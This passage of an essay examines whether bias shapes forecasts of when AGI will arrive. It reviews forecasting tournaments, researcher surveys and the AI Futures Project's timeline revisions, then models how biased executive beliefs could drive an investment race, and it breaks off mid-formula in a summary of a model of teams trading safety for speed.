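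This could also apply to AI. A founder who pitches to investors every week and a critic who writes a weekly newsletter both know which side they are on before they read a new result. An engineer or civil servant who never has to defend a timeline in public may read it more evenhandedly. But the order test would miss some kinds of bias. A wish that simply tripled someone's odds would have the same effect whether it came before or after the evidence, so the first study doesn't rule out an effect of party loyalty.

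### What a test on AI researchers would need

A comparable test would first record each researcher's timeline, what they hope will happen, and how strongly they think each possible result would support early AGI. It would then need a real AI evaluation that none of them had seen, because experts would recognise a published one and might realise that an invented one was fake. Half the researchers could judge the methods before learning the result and half afterwards. If optimists and sceptics rated the methods similarly before learning the result but differently afterwards, they would be applying a double standard.

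To find out whether motive causes disagreement, experimenters would have to change what some researchers want. They can't assign shares in Anthropic at random. They could compare employees before and after they sell their shares, but people who sell when they leave a company also lose access to its secrets, which could also change their forecasts. It would be easier to copy Little and Nunnari and randomly assign researchers to argue that AGI will or won't arrive by 2035, telling half of them which side to take before they read the evidence and the other half afterward.

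Another option is to compare how people respond to hypothetical and real results. According to Little and Nunnari, Lilley and Wheaton gave people the same information either as a fact or as a hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason to resist something that may not be true. People changed their beliefs less when they thought the information was real, especially if it was unfavourable. An experimenter could ask some AI researchers how their timelines would change if a model achieved a certain score, then tell others that a model had achieved it.

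Celniker calculated that he needed at least 434 people in each of his first two experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. Surveys have reached more AI researchers than that, so recruiting enough of them for a similar experiment would be possible. Only a handful of people run leading AI companies, which is too few to test executives this way.

### Different rules about what counts as evidence

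People can also disagree because they follow different rules about which evidence to use. In May 2026 Cotra compared science to a court, where a judge makes the jury ignore rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour can be good evidence in the Bayesian sense. Scientific norms similarly exclude many arguments that would move a rational person, so science reaches the truth more slowly than some individuals do. In 1896, for example, Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

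Cotra thinks the norms are worth having because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and it is easier to check whether a study followed its published plan than whether its author is honest. She strongly disagrees with the researchers who wrote that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, but she has more sympathy for them than most people who share her worries do. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. But she also thinks there is a serious chance that the same caution will get us killed, because AI is changing so fast.

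Her argument is about the danger of AI, but it also applies to dates. Suppose four independent clues each favour early AGI with a likelihood ratio of 2, and none would pass peer review. They might include a leaked test result or an engineer's account of a week's work. A fast reader multiplies the ratios to get 16 and raises the probability of early AGI from 30% to 87%. A cautious reader who waits for established findings stays at 30%. Both rules are defensible, although the cautious reader's is better suited to deciding what to publish than what to believe. A scientist could refuse to cite any of the four clues and still privately think AGI is probably close.

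A cautious rule is fair only if it applies in both directions. Someone who ignores engineers' stories about how much AI helps them, but repeats stories about chatbots making silly mistakes, isn't following the rule. It is also a mistake to treat a claim as false because nobody has established it. Arrhenius was right, even though Cotra calls his argument speculative too.

Cotra hopes that rapid progress will also make it easier to agree. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human watching, and we now know the answers. If she is right, people who draw conclusions quickly from early evidence and people who are more cautious should disagree somewhat less as the evidence becomes more conclusive.

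### Where priors and trust come from

The main objection to this view is that a person's priors and trusted sources can result from earlier bias. In the table above, the unbiased colleague starts at 56%, with no reason given. If that figure came from misreading several years of evidence, a rational response to the next result still leads to 72%, when the evidence as a whole justifies 46%.

*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who want the truth can have good reason to trust their own side, because if they think it is right about most things, they should expect it to be right about the next thing too. But the other side can use the same argument, and at least one side is wrong.

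The essay on AI risk theory calls this kind of reasoning only locally rational, because it assumes that one's own priors and friends are the reliable ones. The author doubts that a process is fully rational if two equally intelligent people can disagree because they first encountered different evidence and people. On the experiments, he concludes that a good fraction of confirmation bias probably comes from motive, and admits that his own priors influence this judgment.

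The objection doesn't show that any particular prior is biased. Someone who has watched AI projects fail for 30 years has real evidence for expecting delays, as does someone who expects speed after watching AI pass one test after another. But it does mean "we just have different priors" shouldn't end the argument. We can still ask what a prior rests on, and whether its holder would accept the same grounds from an opponent. Trust is easier to check, because sources make predictions. Someone who trusts Häggström more than Marcus, or the reverse, should be able to name forecasts that one got right and the other got wrong.

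## How forecasts have fared and how forecasters have revised them

The target dates of some AI forecasts have already passed, so we can check whether people expected too much or too little. Many forecasters have also changed their minds since, and the pattern of changes can sometimes reveal a bias that a single right or wrong forecast can't.

The oldest predictions were mostly too early. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when the forecaster was writing, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's.

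Shorter-range forecasts have done better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and seven years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The direction of the error depended on what they were forecasting, which counts against any theory that people are simply too hopeful or too doubtful about AI.

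### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the best-documented test of forecasters, began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did on them.

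Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions testing understanding of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI achieved this in July 2025.

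| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence, because all four are largely explained by language models improving faster than expected.

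The superforecasters also did better than the experts on some other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

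Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. A general habit of predicting little change would produce both results, without any special resistance to the idea of rapid AI progress. This habit usually serves forecasters well. Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen.

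The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so accuracy on these questions gives little guidance about whose AGI timeline to trust. One of the remaining questions bears more directly on AGI timing. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while domain experts gave it 9%.

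### Forecasts made since 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, but most later forecasters also underestimated AI progress, according to Todd (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compares forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of falling for company hype. He concludes that he was too cautious. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

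Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Todd joined in August 2025. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| What people were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
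| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

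Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. If scores grow by a constant percentage, it is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. This second mistake is exponential growth bias, and he made it even though he forecasts AI for a living. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

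The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast still looks reasonable, because it covered any date before 2040.

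Todd's comparison is useful but informal. He scored his own forecasts, and by his account the ones in his March 2025 article weren't formal forecasts. Of the five formal ones he made for LEAP, three fell within his stated range and the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred. The measures aren't independent, because better models raise scores, time horizons and revenue together. Progress was unusually fast during the 18 months he chose, so anyone who had expected the slower trend to return would score poorly. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

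One group of forecasters got 2025 about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey taken around the start of that year. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the final score was 72.6%. The one large miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI.

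The respondents were not typical, as their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. They had chosen to answer a survey about AI progress and may have followed the subject more closely than others, so their accuracy doesn't show that people with early timelines are better forecasters. Being right about benchmark scores in one year also doesn't show that they are right about 2030.

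### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits this fairly well, since it came true at Anthropic a few months late and elsewhere later still. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which published Todd's original article, similarly argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that leaders want to promote their work and raise money but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

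Todd's rule is hard to prove wrong because it allows an event to arrive at any time up to three times later than the leader said. Leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can score them as the tournament scored its participants. The record should also include the forecasts by Musk and Altman that failed in 2025, and any that people have forgotten because nothing came of them. Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 was correct.

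An error that seems small over six months can also be costly over longer periods. If a leader says AGI will pay off in three years and it takes nine, the forecast is still acceptable under the same rule. But for the investor in the earlier example, who wants a return of 20% a year, a $100 million payoff is worth $58 million today if it comes in three years and only $19 million if it comes in nine.

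The boldest forecasts have not yet been resolved. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction specific enough to check and gave it a probability of about 6%. It also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better.

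### What researchers have told AI Impacts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about their timelines several times since 2016. Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by about 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in October 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

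Some of the shift in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could come from who answered, because the respondents were mostly different people. The 2022 survey had 738 participants and the 2023 survey had 2,778, drawn from six conferences and journals instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts were heavily overrepresented.

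The wording of the question changed the forecasts much more than a year of news did. The 2023 survey's much later date of 2116 was for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating the last occupation should take another 69 years after machines can do every task. Perhaps people think of judges and nursery teachers when asked about occupations, and of spreadsheets when asked about tasks. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a settled timeline in mind.

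Researchers' dates also depend on how the survey asks for them. AI Impacts gives some people fixed probabilities and asks for years, such as the year by which there is a 50% chance. It gives others fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and asks for probabilities. The second form tends to produce later dates.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the answers into one headline year takes further choices. Each respondent gives only three points, so an analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine everyone's curves. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, but doesn't say when the chance reaches 50%. If it keeps rising at the rate between the last two answers, it reaches 50% after 65 years. If the researcher thinks there is a 55% chance that nobody will ever build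 such machines, it never reaches 50%. An analyst who wanted an early or a late headline year could find a defensible method that produces one, so comparisons between years mean little unless the analysts used the same method each time.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results only recently. The 2054 forecast for AI solving a major mathematical problem comes from this round. That forecast was almost 30 years too late, and half of the researchers expected the solution to take even longer.

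### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP avoids one weakness of those surveys by questioning the same people more than once. Its panel includes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Level 7 on its scale is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

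The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Overall, 74% of people ended within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more than that. A small average rise can therefore hide many people who interpreted the events of the same nine months in opposite ways.

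These figures are about AI's impact, not about when AGI will arrive. LEAP asked for AGI dates in its 2026 survey, using a demanding definition. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. LEAP asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists.

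The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote 2050 as the experts' AGI date, but it applies only to the cases in which AGI arrives this century. Treating the median answers as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

80% × 50% = 40%

and it reaches 50% only around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

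Another LEAP figure has misled people more seriously. The panel's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, including AI that outcompetes any human software engineer, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Someone quite unsure how fast progress will be could give the same answer. The number is a forecast of a vote, and we can't tell from it how likely anyone thought rapid progress was. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report in November 2025.

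LEAP is also relevant to the view that incentives inflate belief in early AGI. If working in the industry made people optimistic, LEAP's industry experts should have forecast faster progress than its economists or policy experts. In the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so most of them had less to gain from early AGI than a founder does.

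### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has since publicly revised its forecasts several times and explained why. One milestone in its forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group uses "AGI" for a later milestone, when an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

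| When | What changed | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 to 2028 | New models, among other reasons |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier: Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and the quality of new models |
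| August 2026 | The same medians moved to November 2027 and January 2030 | AI's effect on programmers' speed, and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | The whole group came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress |

Newspapers reported the shift in late 2025 as a retreat, and some exaggerated it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that they compared the group's old most likely year with a new median. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is much later. Comparing the two makes it look as if the person had changed their mind even if they hadn't.

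Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts of their scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since risen above the prediction.

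The revision in April went the other way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons, which overlap. They switched to METR's newer measurements, added new models and shortened their estimate of how quickly time horizons double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. All of this comes from much the same data. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months:

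4 months × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months

He moved his forecast by roughly a year and a half, in good part because of his impression of a new model. A hopeful or fearful person could easily overrate that kind of evidence, though nothing shows that he was wrong to make the change.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two new methods in August. The simpler one starts from how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling. Kokotajlo guessed a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The waiting time is then

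5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. Most of the evidence for these inputs consists of programmers' estimates of their own speed, and METR's first trial showed how wrong those can be.

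Kokotajlo was struck that his methods based on time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue all gave similar dates, and became somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs. The group's members tried to choose them before looking at the results, although Lifland looked at the simple model's results before settling on his numbers. The August forecasts also assumed that nothing except technical limits would slow AI down. Not all members had assumed this before, so some of the change in the forecasts may come from the new assumption.

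The largest recent revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. He had also given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

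If METR's estimate is right, a large revision was the correct response. But a result that was very unlikely under a model can mean that the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times. The authors say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their attempts to explain why the model had failed were highly preliminary.

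Other forecasters have also moved in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became less confident of very early dates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), because the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible that year hadn't happened. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved towards expecting faster progress. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be around 20 times longer. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor, who had called early timelines a scam, marked as false a skeptical forecast she had made in 2023 about word puzzles and wrote that she had underestimated language models.

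### What uneven updating would look like

Changing a forecast often, or by a lot, is not a sign of bias. What matters is whether someone could have predicted the direction of the change. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by a set date a 30% chance and is waiting for a test result. If AGI is coming by then, a strong result has an 80% chance, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. Overall, there is a 38% chance of a strong result, which would raise the forecast to 63%, and a 62% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to about 10%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely they are, is

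0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%

which is where the forecaster started. This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. If you expect to be more confident next month, on average, you should be more confident already. A forecaster whose probability keeps rising in small steps, so that one rise makes another likely, has probably been underreacting to the evidence all along.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, always has a median date about 14 years away. If five years pass without AGI, the median predictably moves five years later. This is one reason other than bias why forecasters in different decades might all have named a date about 20 years ahead.

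Even a probability for a fixed date can drift. A forecaster might give AGI a 54% chance of arriving within 15 years, then, after five years without AGI, a 40% chance of arriving in the remaining ten. The fall balances the possibility that AGI would have arrived in those five years and raised the probability to 100%. But a record examined before AGI arrives can show only the fall, so its forecasts should drift gently downward if there is no other news. A series of rises is therefore more striking than a series of falls.

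A second test compares how forecasters react to evidence for and against early AGI. Suppose a forecaster writes down in advance that one result would double their odds of early AGI and another would halve them. If they then double their odds after the first result but cut them by less than half after the second, they are discounting evidence against early AGI, like the reader in the earlier example whose estimate rose from 30% to 93%. The forecaster has to record the ratios beforehand because almost any reaction looks reasonable once the result is known.

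Hardly any of the records meet either standard. The AI Impacts surveys mostly sampled different people, and two changes in the forecast date are too few to show a pattern. LEAP's matched panel follows the same people, but they have revised their forecasts of AI's impact only once, and nobody recorded how strong they considered the intervening news. They revised upward after nine months of surprisingly fast progress, as unbiased people would have done too.

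The AI Futures Project comes closer, because the same people have revised their forecasts repeatedly and published their reasoning. Their medians moved later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way about a quarter of the time, so this isn't evidence of bias. The revisions in both directions count against the idea that Kokotajlo accepts only evidence for early AGI. They don't show that he weighs evidence for early and late AGI correctly, because nobody can say whether the slow progress of 2025 was as strong evidence as METR's estimate in 2026.

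Benchmark forecasts provide the best evidence of a predictable error. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament's participants had underestimated AI's progress. In November and December, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, and luck could account for one or two of them.

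The panel's forecast again looked too low the following spring. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. By then, someone who knew these records could reasonably have bet that the panel's next benchmark forecast would also be too low. An error that predictable is systematic, although the accurate forecasts for 2025 show that not everyone made it.

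People may underestimate progress on benchmarks because they expect fast trends to slow down, misread exponential growth or don't follow the latest models. None of these requires wanting AI progress to be slow, so the error alone doesn't show motivated reasoning. That would take evidence that the size of someone's error depends on what they want to be true.

LEAP's 2026 survey contains a hint of such a pattern. Among superforecasters, 70% expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The groups that were more positive about AI also gave earlier median dates for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. But three groups are very few, and they also differ in their knowledge of AI and forecasting experience. A much better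 test would compare individuals within each group and check whether those who fear AI also revise their forecasts less after AI performs well.

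## How biased beliefs could drive an investment race

In an investment race, each competitor spends more, or sooner, because it expects its rivals to do so. A biased belief could start one if an executive overestimates the chance of early AGI, perhaps because of the incentives to predict it, and the company spends more than it otherwise would. Rivals notice and raise their own spending for fear of being left behind. By then all the companies have money and reputations at stake, which makes bad news harder to accept and the original belief harder to correct. Even if they do correct it, they can't easily recover the money they have spent on data centres, whereas a forecaster who was wrong about AGI can publish a new number.

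Nobody appears to have traced all four steps in the AI industry. The evidence on overconfidence and spending comes from managers in other businesses, and most of what we know about how rivals respond comes from mathematical models.

### Managers who overrate their prospects

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2005) studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. To measure overconfidence without relying on what executives said, they looked at stock options. A chief executive's job and wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious one cashes in options once they are worth a lot. Malmendier and Tate classified those who held on much longer as overconfident. These executives increased investment more than others did when the company had plenty of its own cash, but held back when it didn't, apparently because they thought the market undervalued the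 company's shares and didn't want to sell new ones cheaply.

This is evidence that an executive's optimism can change what a company spends. But the optimism was about the executive's own company, not a technology. AI companies have also been willing to sell shares. For example, Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

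*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) found that experienced managers at a chain of food and drink shops were just as overconfident as newer ones. Every quarter the company ranked the managers, paid bonuses that depended on the ranking and sent everyone the full table. The researchers asked 239 managers which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. For the 77 managers with long enough records, they compared the answer with a statistical forecast based on the manager's past results. Of these managers, 48% predicted a better result than the forecast and 21% predicted a worse one.

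The managers also had to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned about two months before. Of those who answered, 56% remembered their rank as better than it was by roughly ten places or more, and 24% remembered it as worse by that much. The top performers remembered accurately. Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter, which suggests that they based their predictions on an inflated memory of their past performance.

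Similarly, The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* summarises three studies in which about 900 investors remembered their past investments as better than they were. Professional fund managers may also learn more from good results than from bad ones. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites a study by Choi and Lou in which managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, but not measurably less actively after a year of falling behind it.

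The shop managers received clear feedback four times a year and had money at stake, yet many stayed overconfident. AI executives get much less feedback about when AGI will arrive. However, people seem most prone to bias where self-image is involved, and a manager's rank reflects on the manager personally. An executive's view of when AGI will arrive may be less personal, at least until the executive has announced a date and built a company around it. The overconfident managers also performed no worse than the others, so their optimism may have done them little harm.

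### A race between two firms

An invented example shows how one firm's belief can change what another firm does. Two firms are each deciding whether to invest in AGI, at a cost of 150. If the technology succeeds, a lone investor wins 1,000, and two investors win 500 each. A firm that stays out while its rival succeeds loses 1,500, because the rival takes over its existing business. Each firm multiplies the prize and the loss by the probability it gives to success. A firm that believes the probability is 10% and invests alone therefore expects

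10% × 1,000 − 150 = −50

| The firm's belief | Only this firm invests | Both invest | Only the rival invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | −100 | −150 | 0 |
| 20% | 50 | −50 | −300 | 0 |

The firm that puts the probability of AGI at 10% stays out if its rival does, since 0 is better than −50. The firm that puts it at 20% invests whatever its rival does, because 50 is better than 0 and −50 is better than −300. Once the first firm realises this, it expects to lose 100 by investing or 150 by staying out, so it invests even though it still thinks AGI is improbable.

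If the evidence really justifies 10%, the second firm's bias has caused the race. Even a moderate bias can do this. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, which is less than the tripling caused by the founder's wish in the earlier example. The second firm may not even be biased. If it privately believes 10% but tells investors 20%, and the first firm believes the announcement, the first firm will invest just the same.

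Two firms that both believe 10% can also end up racing. If neither invests, neither has a reason to start. But if each expects the other to invest, each prefers −100 to −150, and their fears come true. A firm in this example should invest if

*p* × (1 + *r*) > 0.15

where *p* is the probability it gives to success and *r* is the probability it gives to its rival investing. At *p* = 10%, the firm invests once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Bias can therefore start a race, but two unbiased firms can start one without it.

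Bias can also keep a firm out of the race. With these numbers, a firm that puts its chance of success below 7.5% won't invest, whatever its rival does. If the true probability is 10% and the firm's estimate is too low because it dismisses rapid progress, it gives up an expected 50 by staying out after its rival has invested.

The cost of losing matters as much as the chance of AGI. If the loss were 500 instead of 1,500, a firm that put the chance of AGI at 10% would expect to lose 50 by staying out and 100 by joining, so it would stay out even if its rival invested. An executive who is right about the date but exaggerates the harm of a rival winning could therefore start a race too. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, makes the related argument that the case for racing by powerful nations and other major developers underestimates the risks, overestimates the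 benefits to the winner and neglects the alternatives.

### Cutting corners on safety

The two firms decide only whether to spend, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are already racing and choose how much safety to give up to win. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

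A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

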